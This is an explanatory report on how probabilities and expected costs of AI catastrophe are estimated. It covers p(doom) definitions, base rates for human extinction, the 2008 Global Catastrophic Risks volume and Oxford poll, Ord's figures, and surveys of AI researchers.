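# Estimating the Probability and Expected Cost of an AI Catastrophe

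## Basic ideas: probabilities, expected values and error bars

Estimates of AI catastrophe risk are the probabilities that researchers, forecasters and AI company staff assign to artificial intelligence killing a large part of humanity or permanently ending human control of the future. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express, a Canadian newspaper, follows a 2023 New York Times article in tracing the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and lists recent values of 0.1, 10 and 100 per cent. Multiplying a probability by the size of a loss gives an expected loss, which a government or a charity can compare with the cost of prevention.

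In September 2026 one of these numbers set off a public argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* printed the post word for word, but other outlets reported it differently. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits "more than", and the summary puts the event "in the future" and adds the condition "without proper safeguards". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the deadline to 2030. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade", though the article itself uses "the next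 decade". L'Express credited the figure to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation had prompted Hubinger's post.

Even the original wording can be read in more than one way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, remedies vague predictions by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is of little use when the forecast is that everyone dies. A forecast should still define the event and give a date, and Hubinger's sentence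 does this better than several of the retellings do.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

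The second half of the definition matters most for AI, because it includes outcomes in which people survive. Of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, only "bangs" involve sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches its potential, and the other two classes describe advanced civilisations that achieve very little of theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen gradually and leave people alive and even prosperous. This report uses "existential catastrophe" for all of these outcomes.

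A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale that need not be permanent, and the threshold varies from study to study. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set it at about 10 per cent of the world's population *affected*, with recovery still possible. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters, asked about events in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive *die* within five years. The 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, is one of Grey and Segerie's historical examples, but it would not meet the panel's threshold because it killed well under a tenth of humanity. The choice of threshold can change an estimate greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at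 least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 5 per cent assuming rapid AI progress and 1 per cent assuming slow progress.

Extinction is harder to bring about than mass death because people live in scattered places and in very different conditions, and some would probably adapt. A column in El Cronista, *¿El fin de la humanidad por culpa de la IA?*, mentions a forecaster who pointed to two practical limits on killer robots, their battery life and the amount of ammunition they could carry. So one person can give three different numbers without contradiction. The table gives an invented example for the years to 2100.

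| Outcome caused by AI | Probability | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe (over 10% die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% | yes | yes | yes |
| Over 10% die; survivors permanently lose control | 1% | no | yes | yes |
| Few die; humans permanently lose control | 4% | no | yes | no |
| Over 10% die; civilisation recovers | 3% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 90% | no | no | no |
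| **Total for each term** | | **2%** | **7%** | **6%** |

If asked for their p(doom), this person might say 2, 6, 7 or 10 per cent, depending on what the questioner seems to mean. The 10 per cent is the chance that at least one of the bad outcomes happens. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. Published figures may therefore differ partly because people use the word differently.

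### Probability as a degree of belief

An insurer can estimate how often a city's drivers crash by counting past crashes. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, which has never happened, so the figures in this debate are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly a person believes something will occur. Choices between prizes can define these numbers. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent probability would value a prize for the event happening as much as the same prize for drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten balls. This definition still works for extinction, even though no one could collect the prize.

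Bostrom argued that decisions have to rest on probabilities of this kind. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom nonetheless considered the test an existential risk, because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew at the time.

Critics doubt that the AI estimates deserve the same standing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how people would react if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. People would ask for evidence, and they argue that no validated method supports the estimates for AI extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related point. When a superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments)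 gives a ceasefire a 17 per cent chance, the number is informative because the same person has given 17 per cent to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17 per cent of them happened. This match is called calibration, and it can't be checked for p(doom) because there is no set of comparable questions.

*how do we make uncertainty usable*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that people already use numbers for one-off events. A company cannot go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, yet investors account for the chance of bankruptcy when they price it. The comparison is limited because companies fail all the time and investors who keep misjudging them lose money, whereas extinction has no comparable past cases and no such correction. A subjective probability still states a belief precisely enough for others to dispute it and to use it in a decision, though this precision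 is not evidence that the probability is accurate.

Many estimates are also conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Hubinger's claim is conditional because it applies only "without proper safeguards". Suppose safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of failing, and extinction has a 20 per cent chance if they fail and no chance otherwise. The unconditional probability of extinction is then 10 per cent. Confusing the conditional and unconditional probabilities would double or halve the reported risk.

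A probability can also be written as odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. For a probability p the odds are p / (1 − p), so 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99 and 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because updating them on new evidence takes only a multiplication. If a laboratory result is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, a person who sees it should multiply their odds by four. Someone at 1 to 99 should move to 4 to 99, which is just under 4 per cent, and someone at 1 to 4 should move to 4 to 4, which is 50 per cent. The same result has widened the gap between their probabilities from 19 percentage points to 46.

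### Averages and expected value

The mean of a set of estimates is their sum divided by their number, and the median is the middle one when they are listed in order. If three advisers estimate 1, 2 and 20 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is about 7.7 per cent. A single high estimate can raise the mean without changing the median, so there is serious dispute in this field about which to use.

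With two advisers the mean and the median coincide, so a simpler case will do to explain expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. Suppose a minister trusts two advisers equally, and they put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 and 20 per cent. Equal trust means giving each figure half the weight, so the minister's own probability should be 10.5 per cent. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the expected loss is

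0.105 × 8.3 billion ≈ 870 million lives.

In this example, either nobody dies or everybody does. The expected value of 870 million deaths is a weight for use in decisions, not a possible outcome. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves 0.001 × 8.3 billion, or 8.3 million, lives in expectation. That figure is the same whichever adviser is right, because the policy reduces the risk by the same amount in both cases.

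A policy that removes a tenth *of the risk*, by contrast, saves 8.3 million lives in expectation if the first adviser is right and 166 million if the second is, for an average of about 87 million. Nearly all of that average comes from the second adviser's estimate, so the minister's decision now depends on how much to trust that adviser.

The multiplication is also valid only if both advisers meant extinction. If they meant a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected loss is a tenth as large. If the second adviser meant permanent loss of control, with most people still alive, the number of deaths is the wrong measure of the loss.

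### What an error bar can show

An error bar is a range around an estimate. In this field it can show disagreement between people, sampling error or one person's uncertainty. If half of 100 surveyed experts answer 1 per cent and half answer 20 per cent, the mean is 10.5 per cent, and an error bar showing disagreement would run from 1 to 20 per cent.

Sampling error is much smaller. It arises because the survey reached only some members of a larger group. If the 100 experts were a random draw from that group, a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range built to capture the group's true average in about 95 of every 100 such surveys) would run from roughly 8.6 to 12.4 per cent. With 10,000 experts it would shrink to roughly 10.3 to 10.7 per cent, although half of them would still answer 1 per cent and half 20. The interval shows how precisely the survey estimates the group's average opinion,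 so surveying more experts would not reveal whether that opinion is wrong.

A range is harder to interpret when one person gives it for their own probability. An adviser might say "10 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 30". The 10 per cent already expresses doubt about whether the event will happen, so the range makes sense if it describes how far the adviser's number might move with better information.

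*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to illustrate ignorance about a probability. A person has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

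Two estimates of 25 per cent can differ in the same way. One may come from someone who claims to know the whole situation and has weighed it 25 to 75 against catastrophe. The other may come from someone who assigns 0.1 per cent to the evidence for catastrophe, 0.3 per cent to the evidence against it and 99.6 per cent to ignorance, which gives the same ratio of for to against. Someone who must decide today on expected value alone can treat the two estimates as the same, since only the 25 per cent enters the calculation. The difference matters when deciding what to do next, because a year of research could change the second estimate a lot but should barely change the first. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against, but grants that the answers would still be "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

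### Time horizons

An estimate for the next ten years and an estimate for the rest of the century are not comparable until someone says how the risk spreads over time. One possibility is a constant risk, with the same 10 per cent chance in every decade that humanity reaches. From late 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 7.4 decades. Adding up 10 per cent 7.4 times would give 74 per cent, which is too high, because a catastrophe in the 2080s can only happen to a world that has come through the decades before. The correct method multiplies the chances of survival:

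1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54.

The risk by 2100 is therefore about 54 per cent. The other possibility is a one-off danger at a single transition, such as the first construction of an AI system far more capable than people. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at that transition and is safe afterwards, the risk by 2100 is 10 per cent, and a longer horizon does not raise it. Two people can agree about the next ten years and still differ by 44 percentage points on the risk by 2100. Someone who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should put the risk at 32 per cent, the average of the two.

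The same arithmetic shows how much the slip from "the next decade" to "by 2030" matters. September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years. At a constant rate, a 10 per cent risk over ten years is only about 4.4 per cent over that period. Conversely, a 10 per cent risk by the end of 2030 implies about 22 per cent over a full decade, more than twice Hubinger's lower limit.

Real forecasts can fall between the two pictures. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. These figures imply a risk of about 2 per cent per decade between 2030 and 2050 and about 1 per cent per decade from 2050 to 2100, so it falls but does not disappear. Each figure is a separate median, so together they may not match any single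 expert's view.

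## Base rates and the early risk literature

Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Human extinction has never happened, so it has no such frequency, but fossils show roughly how long humanity has survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that length of time to estimate an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

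### The record of human survival

In one model, natural hazards carry the same small chance of extinction every year, written μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), about two in a billion, so a risk that high is very hard to reconcile with the fossil record. If the risk were 1 in a million, the chance would be 82 per cent, and our survival would be unsurprising.

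The upper limit on natural extinction risk depends on how much luck one is willing to assume in humanity's survival so far. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared possible annual extinction rates with a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million. Surviving for 200,000 years is a tenth as likely at 1 in 87,000 a year as at the negligible rate, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. They conclude with modest confidence that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, these limits come to roughly 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01 per cent a century.

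These comparisons measure how well a rate explains the record, not how probable the rate is. Someone who initially thought 1 in 14,000 a million times more plausible than 1 in 100 million should, after seeing the record, think the two equally plausible. Few people would start with that view, so the ceiling is fairly reliable in practice.

A more serious worry is that only species that survive can estimate their own extinction rate. If any species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that makes the estimate will look back on a long record, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by treating the development of science as a chance event with its own rate. If extinction rates were high, the survivors would mostly be species that developed science unusually early, and they would see a short record behind them. A long record therefore still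 counts against high rates, and in this model the upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The method fails only if science takes a fixed or nearly fixed time to develop, with almost no chance of coming early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because modern behaviour such as artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia.

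Other species and past disasters give a rough check on the ceiling. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species, which is below the ceiling. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with it, because by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

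The ceilings apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how large the excluded risks can be. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest ceiling.

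The formula cannot put a ceiling on the risk from AI. Nobody has lived alongside AI systems able to overpower humanity, so t is zero and e^(−μt) equals 1 for every μ. Counting from the start of AI research in 1956 does not help much. Seventy years of survival gives a one-in-ten ceiling of about 3.3 per cent a year, which still allows a 96 per cent risk over a century. The assumption of a constant rate also fails, because AI systems in the early decades were too weak to overpower humanity.

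### The 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Researchers who wanted to compare AI with asteroids had to compare a hazard with no historical record to one with a very good record. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) attempted this in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, whose 25 contributors cover hazards including supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology and AI.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, but not if it kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion. They saw no need for an exact line in between. Ten million people is about 0.12 per cent of today's population, so the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of a tenth of humanity is more than 80 times higher. The 1918 influenza qualifies easily under the 2008 definition.

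In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković describe the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. They add two categories to the grid of scope and intensity in Bostrom's 2002 paper: a trans-generational scope, which includes everyone who could ever live, and an imperceptible intensity, such as the loss of one hair. Global catastrophic risks are those of at least global scope and at least endurable intensity, and existential risks are now the ones that are both trans-generational and terminal. They note that how much worse existential risks are than other catastrophes depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist.

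Bostrom and Cirkovic do not assign a probability to every cell of this grid. They see no rigorous way to do so for a serious biological attack within a decade or a global totalitarian regime before 2100, whereas craters and astronomical surveys constrain the probability of an asteroid impact fairly tightly. They still included hazards without rigorous estimates in the book, because leaving them out would mean ignoring many of the largest risks, and accepted that the analysis would rely on analogy and subjective judgement.

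Numerical estimates appear mostly for risks with a record of past events. The astronomer William Napier estimates that a person is about as likely to die in an asteroid or comet impact as in air travel, and the geologist Michael Rampino's evidence suggests that a super-eruption occurs at least once every 50,000 years. The figures in the chapter on nuclear terrorism have much weaker support. The chapter cites the political scientist Graham Allison's standing offer to bet, at odds of 51 to 49, that terrorists would carry out a nuclear strike within ten years unless governments took radical new steps against proliferation. Other experts seemed to think a strike much less likely, but none had taken the bet. No strike occurred in those ten years, though that is only slight evidence against odds so close to even.

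Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a black hole or start some other process that destroys the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek answers that cosmic rays, often far more energetic than anything in the planned machines, have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without disaster. Bostrom and Cirkovic add that a careful estimate must also include the chance that the physicists' models contain an error. AI has no comparable natural record, so its risk can't be estimated this way.

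When nobody can estimate a disaster's probability, the judge Richard Posner suggests working backwards from what is spent to prevent it. A government that spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would cost $1 billion is behaving as if the yearly risk were about 1 in 1,000. If that seems too low, the government may be spending too little. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn that this is only a rough guide, because a small budget can be enough even for a large risk if the remedy is cheap and complete.

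The economist Bryan Caplan goes further than any of these and commits to a number with almost no data. Caplan's chapter asks how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The answer is 5 per cent, followed by several conditional probabilities:

- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate but parents keep control of it;
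- 10 per cent if governments regulate the same technology extensively;
- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall;
- 25 per cent if it falls to one.

The conditional figures make the estimate easier to challenge, because a critic can dispute the implied chance of a single world state. If a single world state brings a 25 per cent risk and every other outcome at least 0.1 per cent, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies that Caplan gives a single state a chance of no more than about one in five. Caplan claims only that the numbers clarify debate and oblige people to revise them when evidence arrives, not that they are definitive. He also warns anyone who acts on such estimates that exaggerated fear of some other doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government.

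Two chapters come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of the first, begins with the idea that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose and that whoever did it would probably be surprised. The chapter discusses how errors that psychologists have found in ordinary judgement could affect judgements about catastrophes. Under the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which misleads them about events with no examples. The conjunction fallacy leads people to rate a detailed story as more probable than a simpler claim it includes. Scope neglect means that concern barely grows with the number of victims. Some of these errors would push an extinction estimate up and others down,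 so knowing about them does not show which way to correct a given number.

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI describes a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, as a powerful process for steering the world towards whatever goals it has. Its builders could fail philosophically, by giving it a goal that sounds good but is worthless or terrible when carried out, or technically, by failing to give it the goal they intended. Yudkowsky considers both failures serious existential risks and argues that a jump to superintelligence could be very sudden once machines match human reasoning. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom and Cirkovic give a percentage for the risk from AI, though Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest that AI is arguably the main long-term challenge to humanity and that a friendly superintelligence could remove many other dangers.

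Baum (2009), reviewing the book in *Risk Analysis*, praised its breadth but said its most glaring methodological gap was the lack of a chapter on techniques for assessing expert opinion.

### The 2008 Oxford poll

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of a small, informal questionnaire circulated at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008, the year the book came out. The questionnaire asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians were as follows.

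| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
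| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | not asked | not asked | **19%** |

In the AI row, the median for a billion deaths equals the median for extinction, as if an AI disaster on that scale would almost always kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, though, each median was calculated separately.

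Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and if so the published medians are too high. They also expected distortion from the availability heuristic, from optimism and pessimism, and from unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category a higher total probability when its parts are listed. The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6 per cent, slightly below the participants' 19 per cent for any cause, even though the sum counts nuclear wars twice because "all wars" includes them. Some of the difference may reflect hazards missing from the list, since several participants wrote in totalitarian world government, climate disasters and unknown threats.

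The report does not give the number of respondents, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most experts do. The 5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about AI, and is useful mainly as an early record of what people in this small field believed.

### The figures of Bostrom, Stern and Ord

Bostrom had already published a higher estimate in a 2002 paper. Aird (2020), in a public database of such estimates, records it as probably 25 per cent or more for an existential disaster from any cause. Bostrom's estimate has no deadline and includes disasters that people survive, so it can exceed the poll's 19 per cent without being more pessimistic. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until the end of the century, which is a different event from the other two.

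The Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, is the source of another number in this literature. Economists count future benefits for less than present ones, partly because nobody may be alive to enjoy them, so the review's calculations included a yearly chance of extinction. The figure usually quoted from it is 0.1 per cent, which at a constant rate comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. Aird leaves it out of the database because Stern did not intend it as an estimate, and it should not be listed with the others as evidence because it is an assumption.

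The most influential figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had worked on the upper bound for natural risk. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, accounts for more than half of that, at about 1 in 10. His other estimates are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets.

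The natural hazards on this list add up to about 1 in 5,000 a century, well below the upper limit of about 1 in 870 implied by how long humans have survived. Ord's AI figure, 1 in 10, is about 500 times the natural total, and there is no record to check it against. He tells readers not to treat any of the numbers as objective or precise, and offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude. On that reading, 1 in 10 means something like 3 to 30 per cent.

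Estimates differ even in their order of magnitude. James Fodor, replying to Ord, estimated 0.05 per cent for the next hundred years, although he considered only one route to catastrophe and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50 per cent, at the high end of Aird's database. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, estimated that failures to align AI reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and called this "kind of a random number". Aird adds that many of these people had talked to one another or seen each other's figures, so several answers near 10 per cent are weaker support than the same number of independent ones would be.

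### How researchers arrived at their numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and sorted the available methods into ten types. They judged each type by four criteria: rigour, or how well it uses the scarce evidence; handling of uncertainty, including whether it lets researchers state their doubt and correct their biases; utility, or how much its results help with policy and communication; and accessibility, or how easily a small research group can use it.

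| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
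| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

The analytical arguments use no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which starts from the assumption that the present is a random moment in humanity's whole history. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the present falls outside the first and last 2.5 per cent of that history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, this corresponds to between about 5,100 years (200,000/39) and 7.8 million years (200,000 × 39) remaining. Another version of the argument gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Beard and colleagues use such arguments only to set a starting belief that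 evidence can then update. Evidence about AI is scarce, so that starting belief has a large effect on the final answer.

Models do better when data exist, but they can seem more objective than they are. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Fault trees, which engineers use to trace a system failure back through the combinations of events that could cause it, at least show where people disagree. Bayesian networks do the same for causes that influence one another.

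Of the 66 sources in the review, 45 per cent relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The usual approach was to survey people and report the median, as Vincent Müller and Bostrom did in one of the best-known polls. Beard and colleagues warn that surveys at conferences, like the Oxford one, make it hard to ensure that answers are independent. They also point out that multiplying medians can be misleading. For example, three experts might put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 50, 2 and 20 per cent. Multiplying the two medians gives 10 per cent, but the experts' own overall estimates are 45, 1 and 2 per cent, which have a median of 2 per cent.

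Beard and colleagues describe several techniques that a lone expert could use to improve on simply stating a number. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had evaluated these techniques in 2013. An assessor can split the risk into separate threats and estimate each one, or imagine a series of extinction scenarios and judge what share of possible futures they represent. An assessor can also score the evidence for survival and the evidence for extinction separately and leave the rest unassigned, as Lohn later proposed for AI. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied any of these techniques well to existential risk. They suspect this is partly because researchers worry about their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and showing their reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

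Their main recommendation for AI is structured elicitation. In the Delphi technique, for instance, a panel answers in rounds, and after each round the members see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and may revise their answers. The interviewer can also matter a great deal. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. Manheim then asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and what such a disease would have to be like. Only one specialist still called it impossible, and that one now gave a reason, which was confidence in the public health response. This kind of questioning draws out reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but it cannot check the resulting number against events, and a persistent interviewer may move people towards the interviewer's view.

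Tonn and Stiefel wanted to show one panel the results of every method before it gave a final judgement. Beard and colleagues reject this because it would blend different perspectives into one and discourage empirical work. Errors enter this literature easily, and Aird notes one in Beard and colleagues' own review. In the appendix, they describe the Oxford poll as setting no time frame, although the question specified disasters before 2100.

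Seth Baum replied to the review in 2020. In a summary of that reply, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum notes that Beard and colleagues set the minimum severity at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. Whatever the minimum, an estimate needs both the probability of an event, such as a nuclear war, and the probability that the event would be at least that severe. For AI, a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive must therefore be combined with the probability that its arrival would lead to a catastrophe of that severity.

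Baum also sees a trade-off in the ratings, with methods that score well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tending to score poorly on accessibility. The table mostly fits this pattern, although weighted opinions score poorly on everything. Climate researchers can adapt large models that others built and tested over many years. In 2020 nobody had a comparable model of an AI takeover, and most published AI figures came from the more accessible methods.

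A better estimate may not always be worth the effort. Baum argues that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. The size of the risk matters when the action has large downsides. A government deciding whether to delay a technology with large benefits could reasonably go ahead at Fodor's estimate of 0.05 per cent and delay at Ord's 10 per cent.

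## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

Since 2012, typical answers to surveys about the risk of an AI catastrophe have ranged from 5 per cent to about 50 per cent. Much of that spread depends on who replied, and some of the rest on how the questions were worded.

### The 2012–13 poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013: participants in a Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

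Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", meaning existential catastrophe. Its average probability was 18 per cent across all respondents, 24 per cent among people from the AGI conferences, 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 6 per cent among members of the Greek association.

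The AGI conferences also had the highest response rate, 65 per cent against 10 per cent for the Greek association, and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average to 14 per cent. Neither average is representative of AI researchers in general, because people who attend AGI conferences already take the idea seriously.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences rather than picking experts themselves. In 2016 they contacted everyone they could reach who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 1,634 people in all, and 352 replied (21 per cent). In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17 per cent).

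For the much larger 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found email addresses for 92 per cent of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. Respondents from the four new venues had much the same opinions as those from the original two.

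Two parts of the survey covered catastrophe. All respondents received the long-run question, which follows Müller and Bostrom's format. They were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, the last of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This survey sets a higher bar for high-level machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom did, since the machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

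Respondents also received one of three versions of an extinction question, chosen at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and give the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the deadline differ:

- The general version names "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
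- The century version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The 2023 results were as follows.

| Question | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The general version has a mean more than three times its median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 23 percentage points. With 1,321 replies, the sampling error on the mean is about 1.2 points either way.

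The answers were also fairly stable. The median answer to the long-run question was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean answer fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but the means for the general and control versions changed by about a percentage point or less.

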